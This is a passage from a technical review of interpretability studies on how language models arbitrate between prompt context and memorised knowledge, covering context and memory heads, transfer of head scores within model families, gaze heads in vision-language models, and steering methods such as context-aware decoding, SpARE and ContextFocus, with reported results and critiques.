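Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a terse falsehood, but they still accepted nearly all the passages. Pandere and colleagues attribute this to the passages' coherence. However, the passages also repeat the false answer three to five times and end with a question. Both repetition and wording had large effects in *Memory vs. Context?*. The tuned models received plain text without the usual chat formatting, so users of a chat assistant might see different rates.

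To compare the heads, the researchers scored them with gradients and took the top ten context heads and the top ten memory heads in each version. They measured the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ as

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of ten that share nine heads contain 11 different heads, so $J$ is 9/11, or 0.82. On average, $J$ was 0.74 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.82 in Gemma, so seven to nine heads in each top ten stayed the same. Random sets would rarely share more than one. The researchers had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for gating, and Qwen only just reached it.

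The connections between components changed more. Of the 50 most important connections, the base and tuned versions shared 38 in Llama, 28 in Qwen and 35 in Gemma. The overlap fell further when the researchers compared the top 1,000. They measured this only for terse claims.

They then replaced the outputs of five heads at a time with average values. These are the changes in the share of in-context answers to terse claims, in percentage points:

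| Model | Context heads, base | Context heads, tuned | Memory heads, base | Memory heads, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −31 | −10 | +8 | +4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −41 | −12 | +20 | +15 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −83 | −34 | +10 | +25 |

Replacing five random late heads changed the share of in-context answers by at most three points on average. Replacing the context heads had a smaller effect in the tuned models than in the base models, mainly because the tuned models gave fewer in-context answers to begin with. It reduced the starting share by 46%, 64% and 95% in the base models and by 38%, 55% and 92% in the tuned ones.

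Removing memory heads did much less to restore in-context grounding. It raised tuned Llama's share from 26% to about 30%, and removing some random sets of heads had at least as large an effect. Tuned Gemma's share rose from 37% to about 62%, still well below the base model's 87%.

Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning gates these heads. Their results show that mostly the same heads remain important, but not that changes in those heads make the tuned models more sceptical. They describe each head's role by comparing its push towards the in-context answer, $c$, with its push towards the memorised answer, $m$:

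$$S = \frac{c-m}{|c|+|m|}$$

The average of $S$ moved by less than 0.05 in every family, on a scale from −1 to 1, while behaviour changed by 41 to 50 points. But $S$ doesn't depend on the overall size of the pushes. Pushes of 2 and 1 give 0.33, and so do pushes of 4 and 2, so a head could become stronger without changing $S$. Changes in the feed-forward blocks could also explain why behaviour changed. A more direct test would copy the heads' outputs from the base model into the tuned one and check whether the scepticism disappears.

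The paper also infers that interventions developed on a base model should work on its tuned version. It doesn't report the direct test, which is to choose heads and a strength on the base model and apply both unchanged to the tuned one.

### Reusing a base model's scores

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested part of this question by applying scores from base models to models derived from them. Some derived models follow instructions, while others also process images. For example, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT add image input to the language model Vicuna-7B.

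For each head, the researchers trained a probe to tell from the head's output whether an answer agreed with the context or was made up. The probe's accuracy on new examples is the head's Truth Score. A high score shows that the head's output contains this information, but not that the model uses it.

Head scores in base models and their image-reading descendants correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 when the researchers used the same dataset for both. When they used text for Vicuna and pictures for the LLaVA models, the correlations were still 0.51 to 0.64. The correlations between Vicuna and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, were only 0.04 to 0.08. Choi and colleagues suggest that heads keep their role within a model family because further training barely changes the heads' weights.

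Mistral may still have this kind of head despite the low correlation, because the calculation pairs heads by layer and number, and the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. If head 3 in one model does the same job as head 7 in the other, the calculation compares each with the wrong head.

Choi and colleagues then used the scores to scale every head. In one version of their method, TruthProbe, a head with Truth Score $s$ in a layer with average score $\bar s$ gets the factor

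$$g = 1 + \lambda(s-\bar s)$$

With $\lambda = 6$ and a layer average of 0.65, a head that scores 0.75 gets a factor of 1.6, and one that scores 0.55 gets 0.4.

The table compares scores from the base language model with scores from the image model. The POPE figures are the percentage of correct answers to questions about whether an object is in a picture. The caption figures are the percentage of descriptions that mention an object not in the picture, so lower is better.

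| Model | POPE, no change | POPE, base scores | POPE, own scores | Captions, no change | Captions, base scores | Captions, own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 13.4 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 87.6 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | 85.1 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 11.0 |

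The base model's scores worked about as well as the image model's own, so the scores transfer within a model family. The benefits are mostly small. The caption test used 500 pictures, so the improvement from 11.4% to 10.8% amounts to three captions.

The results on text are harder to interpret. HaluEval asks a model to judge whether an answer is correct or made up. Scaling Vicuna's heads using scores from its base model, LLaMA2-7B, raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 48.5%, while using Vicuna's own scores slightly lowered it. Guessing should give about 50%, and none of the four combinations of model and scores tested reached that. Vicuna's recall rose from 9% to 69%, so the scaling may mainly have made it give one of the two verdicts more often. Das's *Inherited Heads* studied inheritance in audio models, where results depended heavily on how the heads were chosen.

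### The same head in ordinary text

All these tests use prompts designed for a particular task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead looked at what heads do in ordinary text. Their tool, developed at Anthropic, shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and which internal features explain that attention. They used it to study four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

Earlier work had found that one of the heads counts the characters since the last line break. The same head also connects the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the parts of years, since the model splits "1776" into "1" and "776". These three behaviours account for most of what the researchers saw the head do, and its internal activity forms a separate cluster for each. The description is still incomplete, because the head attends strongly within years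 only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor the analysis of features had revealed.

Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the ordinary texts that activated it most were questions of this kind. It was also active in sentiment classification and dialogue, where it copied content that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they have checked only a few examples.

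A third head attends to places that don't belong with the others. In 98% of 185 sentences that wrongly included one foreign city in a list of a country's cities, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had copied information from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

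This example is a problem for methods such as PASTA, in which someone marks the relevant words. If they marked only the charity's name, the method could reduce attention to the unmarked "a", even though the later head reads the information from that position.

Luger and colleagues conclude that a narrow task rarely reveals everything a head does. Their case studies cover only four heads in one model, so they show that a task can miss part of what a head does, but not how often. None of the four heads came from an experiment on knowledge conflicts. Neuronpedia's *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* introduces public displays of more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, where researchers can look for other examples.

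### What removing a head also removes

Removing the character-counting head would also disrupt its processing of years and long words. A test on short words without dates wouldn't detect this damage. Replacing the head's output with an average from prompts about line breaks wouldn't avoid the problem, because that average contains no information about any particular year.

Removing the answer-selection head could cause a more serious problem. An experimenter might remove it because it selects wrong options in a quiz, but if the head also copies relevant content on other inputs, the model could become worse at using evidence from its prompt. PH3 removes dozens of heads at once, which increases the number of possible side effects.

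A more selective intervention would remove only one behaviour from a head's output. If a vector $w$ of length 1 carries that behaviour, the edited output is

$$h' = h - w(w^{\top}h)$$

This leaves every direction at right angles to $w$ unchanged. It might suit the character-counting head, whose outputs form separate clusters, although one behaviour may need several directions. Luger and colleagues suggest a stricter test, splitting such a head into three and checking that the three together reproduce the original, but they haven't done it. The answer-selection head has no obvious place to split, because its activity forms one continuous cloud.

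### Pictures that contradict common sense

A picture can also contradict what a model learned in training. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used pictures of odd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, followed by the words "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With it, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

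LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual word less often when it was given the picture, in 27% of 436 such examples. The researchers used logit attribution to select the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the usual word and the 20 that most consistently favoured the word suggested by the picture. Both groups were mostly in the last layers. The heads that favoured the picture's word gave 61% of their attention to the picture, compared with 29% for the other group. The division therefore resembles the one between context heads and memory heads in text.

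To favour knowledge, the researchers changed the attention weights at the last position. They applied the first change below to the image-favouring heads and the second to the knowledge-favouring heads:

$$a_{\text{image}} \rightarrow (1-\lambda)a_{\text{image}}, \qquad a_{\text{text}} \rightarrow (1+\lambda)a_{\text{text}}$$

The values of $\lambda$ ranged from −3 to 3. At $\lambda = 3$, the first factor is −2 and the second is 4, so the intervention reverses the picture's contribution instead of just removing it.

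This raised LLaVA-NeXT's preference for the usual word from 27% to 74%, and Gemma3-12B's from 18% to 83%. Negative values of $\lambda$ lowered LLaVA-NeXT's preference to 16%. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect. However, the measure only compares two words, so the model could prefer "moon" to "sun" and still write something else. In LLaVA-NeXT at $\lambda = 3$, the usual word's average rank among all possible next tokens fell from third to 31st.

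Ortu and colleagues also checked whether the image-favouring heads are needed for ordinary vision. They set these heads' attention to the picture to zero, and accuracy on POPE, a simple test of which objects are present, stayed at 87% in LLaVA-NeXT and 84% in Gemma3. This suggests that the heads matter more in conflicts than in simple object recognition. But the check used $\lambda = 1$, so it doesn't rule out damage from the stronger settings.

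When Ortu and colleagues repeated the search on pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as blue strawberries, they found many of the same heads. The two sets of 20 image-favouring heads shared 13 in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma3, and the two sets of knowledge-favouring heads shared 10. Random sets would usually share one or none. The heads therefore seem fairly stable across these two kinds of picture, although the researchers selected them again for the second intervention. They didn't test whether the same heads also settle conflicts in text.

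### Directing heads to part of a picture

A model may also have to choose between different parts of the same picture. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about one panel at a time. They scored each head by

$$G_h = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A^h_{k,k}$$

where $A^h_{k,k}$ is the attention from the last position to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$. They selected the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads, or 8.7%.

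They then asked what was happening in the comic without naming a panel, and prevented the selected heads from attending to any panel except one. The model described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time. The rate was 14.6% when they changed 100 other heads instead, and 0.9% when they changed all the heads, because the output broke down. When the researchers switched the target panel while the model was writing, the model finished its current description and then described the new panel, but kept numbering its descriptions in the usual order.

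The same heads also worked on photographs. When their attention was directed to one object, the model named it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for control heads. This is evidence that the heads respond to selected regions more generally, although the method worked less well on small objects.

For other models, Gandikota and Bau searched for the heads again and tried different numbers of them. These are the best results on comics, in per cent:

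| Model | Heads changed | Selected heads | Control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2 | 12.0 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3 | 26.7 |
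| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

Heads that select one region of an image appear in several model families but are weak or absent in LLaVA and Bunny, possibly because the other families train the language model and the image-processing part together. Yet Ortu and colleagues found heads in LLaVA-NeXT that favour the picture over prior knowledge when the two conflict. These are therefore a different kind of head, and a model can have them even when its region-selecting heads are weak or absent.

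*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) adds that gaze heads perform only one step in describing a picture. The top 100 gaze heads included 23 of the 32 heads that the paper identified as reading the next region, but only 3 of the 18 for an earlier step, which it calls binding, and none of the 16 that determine the language of the answer. A search based on attention to the described region therefore misses much of the mechanism.

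### The strength of the intervention

The steering strength often has to be chosen again even when the heads or their scores transfer. Choi and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best strength, $\lambda$, for each model and benchmark. On captions, the best value for LLaVA-1.5 was 7.5 with Vicuna's scores and 4.5 with its own, while for LLaVA-NeXT it was 6.0 with either set of scores. Reusing Vicuna's scores avoided training new probes but still required a search for $\lambda$.

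The best number of gaze heads to change also depends on the model. Within the Qwen3-VL family, it rose from 10 in the smallest model to 500 in the largest. Changing more than 100 heads in the 8-billion-parameter model reduced accuracy because the intervention began to override heads needed for fluent writing.

The size of the attention change mattered less in Gandikota and Bau's experiments, where accuracy stopped improving well before they had completely blocked the other panels. An intervention that already removes most of a head's attention to the alternatives may therefore not need an exact strength. The strength did matter for the scaling used by Ortu and colleagues. LLaVA-NeXT still wrote coherent captions at $\lambda = 3$ but often produced repeated fragments at $\lambda = 10$.

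## Steering context use without selecting heads

If a method that ignores individual heads steers context use as well as one that selects them, controlling context use doesn't require finding those heads, though they may still explain it. So far, head-based methods have not clearly outperformed the alternatives. PH3 beat a plain instruction by less than four points on questions about capitals, and JuICE beat context-aware decoding on average but not on NQ-Swap.

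### Comparing predictions with and without the context

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding. For each token, the model runs once with the context $c$ and the question $x$, and once with the question alone. The method then combines the two logits of every possible next token $t$:

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(t) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(t \mid c, x) - \alpha\,\ell(t \mid x)$$

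This needs the model's logits but no knowledge of its internals. Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, and London and Warsaw are the only possible answers:

| | Logit of London | Logit of Warsaw | Probability of London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0 | 4 | 0.02 |
| With the statement | 3 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Context-aware decoding, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 4.5 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Context-aware decoding, $\alpha = 1$ | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |

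The statement raises London's logit by 3, and at $\alpha = 1$ the method adds another 3. A negative $\alpha$ shifts the prediction towards the model's memory. At $\alpha = -1$, the method returns the prediction the model makes without the context, so it also discards everything else in the passage.

With $\alpha = 1$, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap and from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap. It also rose on ordinary Natural Questions passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%. Among OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, larger models gained more on the two conflict datasets. Two FLAN-T5 models, whose training had included Natural Questions, gained only two to four points on NQ-Swap and lost up to three on the ordinary passages.

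The method amplifies every effect of the context, useful or not. At $\alpha = 1$, it would also double the boost that an irrelevant word gets from appearing in the prompt, an effect that Niu and colleagues call contextual entrainment.

### One direction for following context or memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for where a model chooses between the context and what it learned in training, which context-aware decoding doesn't reveal. Their prompts contain a statement such as "The capital of France is London", a question, and an instruction either to answer only from the context or to ignore it. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly under both instructions, so a model that always copies from the context scores zero.

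They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of this task, which brought it to about 90%. They ran it on pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, and replaced the combined output of all the heads in a layer at the last position with the output from the other run. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 switched the model's preference between London and Paris. London didn't become likely until after layer 24, so the middle layers seem to record which source to use before later layers fetch the answer.

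The researchers then trained a vector $u$ of length 1 so that swapping the part of the residual stream along $u$, after layer 16, swapped the answers. To steer the model without any instruction, they set that part to a fixed value $v$:

$$h' = h - u(u^{\top}h) + v\,u$$

The experiments used $v = 6$ to steer toward context and $v = -6$ to steer toward memory. For example, if $h$ is (2, 5) and $u$ is (1, 0), the edit replaces the 2 with $v$, giving (6, 5) for context or (−6, 5) for memory.

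In the trained model, steering with this direction gave both correct answers for 83% of the pairs, compared with 95% for written instructions. In the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no training on the task, the same direction scored 73%, well above the result with written instructions. The base model scored zero without examples, but with ten solved examples it did better with the direction than with instructions. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B each needed their own direction, which also worked in versions without the training.

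Steering worked best when the model could copy the answer. In an arithmetic test, the models did better when a statement gave a false result for the whole calculation than when it gave one for only part of it. The direction may therefore control copying more than reasoning from the evidence.

### How one direction and many heads can both be right

A single direction doesn't rule out an explanation based on heads, because heads write to the residual stream and read from it. The value along $u$ is a sum of contributions from the token's initial vector $x_0$, the heads and the feed-forward blocks up to that layer:

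$$u \cdot x = u \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} u \cdot h + \sum_{\text{blocks}} u \cdot f$$

Later heads compute their queries from the same residual stream. Ignoring normalisation, changing the value along $u$ by $\delta$ changes a later head's attention score for position $j$ by

$$\frac{\delta\,(W_Q u) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Setting one value can therefore override many heads at once. Suppose twelve heads each add 0.5 to the value, and the model follows the context whenever the total is positive. Removing one head lowers the total from 6 to 5.5, so the answer stays the same. An experimenter who ablated the heads one by one would conclude that none of them mattered, even though together they determine the answer. Setting the value to −6 overrides all twelve, and the model stops following the context.

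This arrangement could also explain Li and colleagues' finding that some heads change roles. A late head that reads the value might retrieve London when the value is positive and Paris when it is negative. Minder and colleagues suspect that layer 24 works like this. But they replaced the output of whole attention layers, so their experiment doesn't identify which heads write or read the value. Ablating known context heads while steering along $u$ would show whether the steering effect depends on them.

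### Editing sparse features

A vector in the residual stream mixes many kinds of information, so changing it to favour one source can disturb something else. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tried to avoid this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a vector $h$ as a combination of a few features from a very large set:

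$$z = \sigma(W(h-b)+b'), \qquad h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Each feature $f_i$ is a direction in the residual stream, and $z_i$ is its strength. The function $\sigma$ prevents negative strengths, and training keeps most strengths at zero.

Their method, SpARE, selects the features whose strengths best predict whether the model will follow the context or its memory. To favour memory, it lowers each context feature by its usual strength, stopping at zero because a strength can't be negative, and raises each memory feature to its usual strength. For example, a context feature with a strength of 2 and a usual strength of 3 drops to 0, while a memory feature with a strength of 1 and a usual strength of 4 rises to 4. SpARE edits only the last position of the prompt, in four to six layers. In Llama3-8B these are layers 13 to 16, close to where Minder and colleagues found their direction in Llama-3.1-8B.

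These are the shares of NQ-Swap questions that received the desired answer, in per cent:

| Model and desired source | No change | Context-aware decoding | Solved examples | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, context | 42.7 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama2-7B, context | 41.7 | 54.7 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, context | 46.0 | 63.1 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Llama3-8B, memory | 26.6 | 33.7 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
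| Llama2-7B, memory | 22.2 | 31.2 | 31.7 | 43.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, memory | 26.3 | 41.2 | 43.1 | 44.1 |

The solved examples show the model answering from the desired source. They come within six points of SpARE in five of the six rows. On a second dataset, Macnoise, the examples lowered Llama3-8B's use of the context from 69.4% to 51.8%, while SpARE raised it to 92.2% and a simpler steering vector raised it to 88.5%. Zhao and colleagues did not include a head-based method in this comparison.

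SpARE has to remove some features and add others. When the researchers only removed the features for the unwanted source, the models gave neither answer, so those features probably carry more than a preference for one source. SpARE also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model, and the researchers had to train their own for Llama2-7B.

### Adding the effect of a passage and an instruction

ContextFocus does without an autoencoder. Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, ran a model on 1,501 questions from NQ-Swap, first alone and then with a passage and an instruction to answer from it. The steering vector is the average difference between the residual streams at the last position:

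$$r = \mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{instruction, passage, question}) - h(\text{question})\big]$$

While the model writes its answer, the method adds $2r$ at every new token in one middle layer, which is layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers tested this on ConFiQA, whose passages contain false facts, such as that the United Kingdom's currency is the Swedish krona. Every prompt told the model to answer according to the context. A stronger version attributed the passage to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". Averaging the published results over ConFiQA's three parts gives these shares of replies with the passage's answer, in per cent:

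| Model | Ordinary prompt | "Bob" prompt | ContextFocus | ContextFocus and "Bob" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 46 | 60 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 48 | 48 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38 | 56 | 51 | 61 |

Steering clearly beat the stronger prompt only in Llama-3.1-8B, and the prompt did better in the 70-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning combined with the "Bob" prompt gave the best results in the two smaller models (67% and 64%). This study doesn't include a comparison with head-based methods either.

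Part of the steering vector's effect comes from the instruction used to build it. On NQ-Swap, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 55.5% of the time without steering. A vector built from the passage alone raised this to 67.0%, one built from the instruction alone to 64.0%, and the combined vector to 75.4%.

ContextFocus needs only one forward pass per token. Llama-3.1-8B took 1.25 seconds per answer with it and 1.91 without, mainly because the steered answers were half as long. A contrastive decoding method took 5.00 seconds. But raising the steering multiplier from 2 to 3 lowered the share of answers from the passage from 70.8% to 57.3%, and at 4, more than half of the replies were visibly repetitive.

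### Believable conclusions

Steering can also reduce belief bias in logical reasoning. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated about 16,000 syllogisms in which validity and believability vary independently. One invalid but believable argument has the premises "All apples are edible fruits" and "All apples are fruits" and the conclusion "All edible fruits are fruits."

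Their steering vector is the average difference between the model's internal states on arguments it judged correctly and on those where believability misled it. They added a multiple of this vector at the last position, about three quarters of the way through the layers. The content effect in the table measures how much believability influences the model's judgements, so lower is better:

| Model | Accuracy | Content effect |
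|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8 → 77.8 | 17.5 → 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3 → 85.3 | 7.1 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |

For the two 3-billion-parameter models, no steering strength did better than no steering. The researchers chose the strength that gave the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect, which can rise even when accuracy falls. When the prompt included solved examples, steering lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%, yet the ratio rose slightly.

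A fixed vector has limited use because valid and invalid arguments benefit from pushes in opposite directions. A second method, K-CAST, therefore chooses the direction separately for each argument. It compares the model's internal state with stored states from labelled examples, then subtracts the vector if most of the nearest stored states come from valid arguments and adds it otherwise. K-CAST reduced the bias in models that the fixed vector had not helped, and raised accuracy by up to about 15 points.

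However, the model's task is to judge validity, so K-CAST estimates the right answer before it steers. Some of its improvement may come from this lookup rather than from weaker belief bias. Comparing K-CAST's answers with the lookup's predictions would separate these two effects. Valentino and colleagues report few side effects on general language ability but only partial transfer to other reasoning tasks.

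### Swapping values that the model produces itself

Steering a model along a direction shows that the direction can change its answers, but the unedited model may not use that direction to choose between the prompt and its memory. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether it does by varying how authoritative a false claim sounds. One prompt contains "The grass is definitely purple", and another presents the same claim as an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed 90% of the authoritative claims and 14% of the rumours.

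The researchers computed an authority direction from the average difference between the two wordings, using only claims that agreed with the model's memory. Adding four times this difference raised the share of rumours that Qwen followed from 14% to 76%. In a stricter test, they swapped the values along the direction between matching prompts in eight layers, so every inserted value was one the model had produced itself.

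Let $p_H$ and $p_L$ be the shares of authoritative claims and rumours that the model follows, and let $p_{H \leftarrow L}$ and $p_{L \leftarrow H}$ be the shares after the exchange. The score is

$$\frac{(p_{L \leftarrow H} - p_L) + (p_H - p_{H \leftarrow L})}{p_H - p_L}$$

The score was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B, while random directions scored close to zero. The formula adds the effects of both swaps, so a complete reversal would score 200%, although the paper describes these figures as shares of the shift that authority causes. On average, each swap moved the models by 15% to 34% of the gap. The result is also less specific in Llama and OLMo, where the strictest control directions did almost as well.

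The directions transferred poorly between subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours scored 9%, while one learned from materials scored 57%. The materials direction scored 68% when the researchers inserted values from colour prompts along it. A high or low value from another subject therefore works if it is inserted along the direction learned from the question's own subject.

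Minder and colleagues' direction transferred better between datasets. Training it on 23 types of relation with explicit instructions may have made it more general than a direction based on colours and claims of authority.

In a further test on states and countries, a direction learned on one subject distinguished authoritative claims from rumours almost perfectly on the other, but changing the value along it had almost no effect on the answers. The test changed only one layer at a time, so changing several at once might have worked better.

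In the study, the effect appears at the last position, mostly in the later layers, and peaks around layers 18 to 20 of Qwen's 28. The study doesn't identify the heads involved. The feed-forward blocks also make their largest contributions in these layers, so a search limited to heads could miss part of the mechanism, although the effect doesn't depend on those contributions. A single direction also doesn't fully describe the effect. Adding a second direction roughly doubled the effect of the swaps in Qwen, but second directions fitted to shuffled labels worked at least as well.

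The distinction between steering a model and finding what it normally uses also applies to heads. Multiplying head 15.7's output by −0.7, as Yu and colleagues did, gives later layers an input they may never receive in ordinary use. A test closer to Shih and colleagues' would swap the head's outputs between matching prompts, one where the model follows the context and one where it follows its memory. Path patching is similar, but PH3 uses it only to choose which heads to remove.
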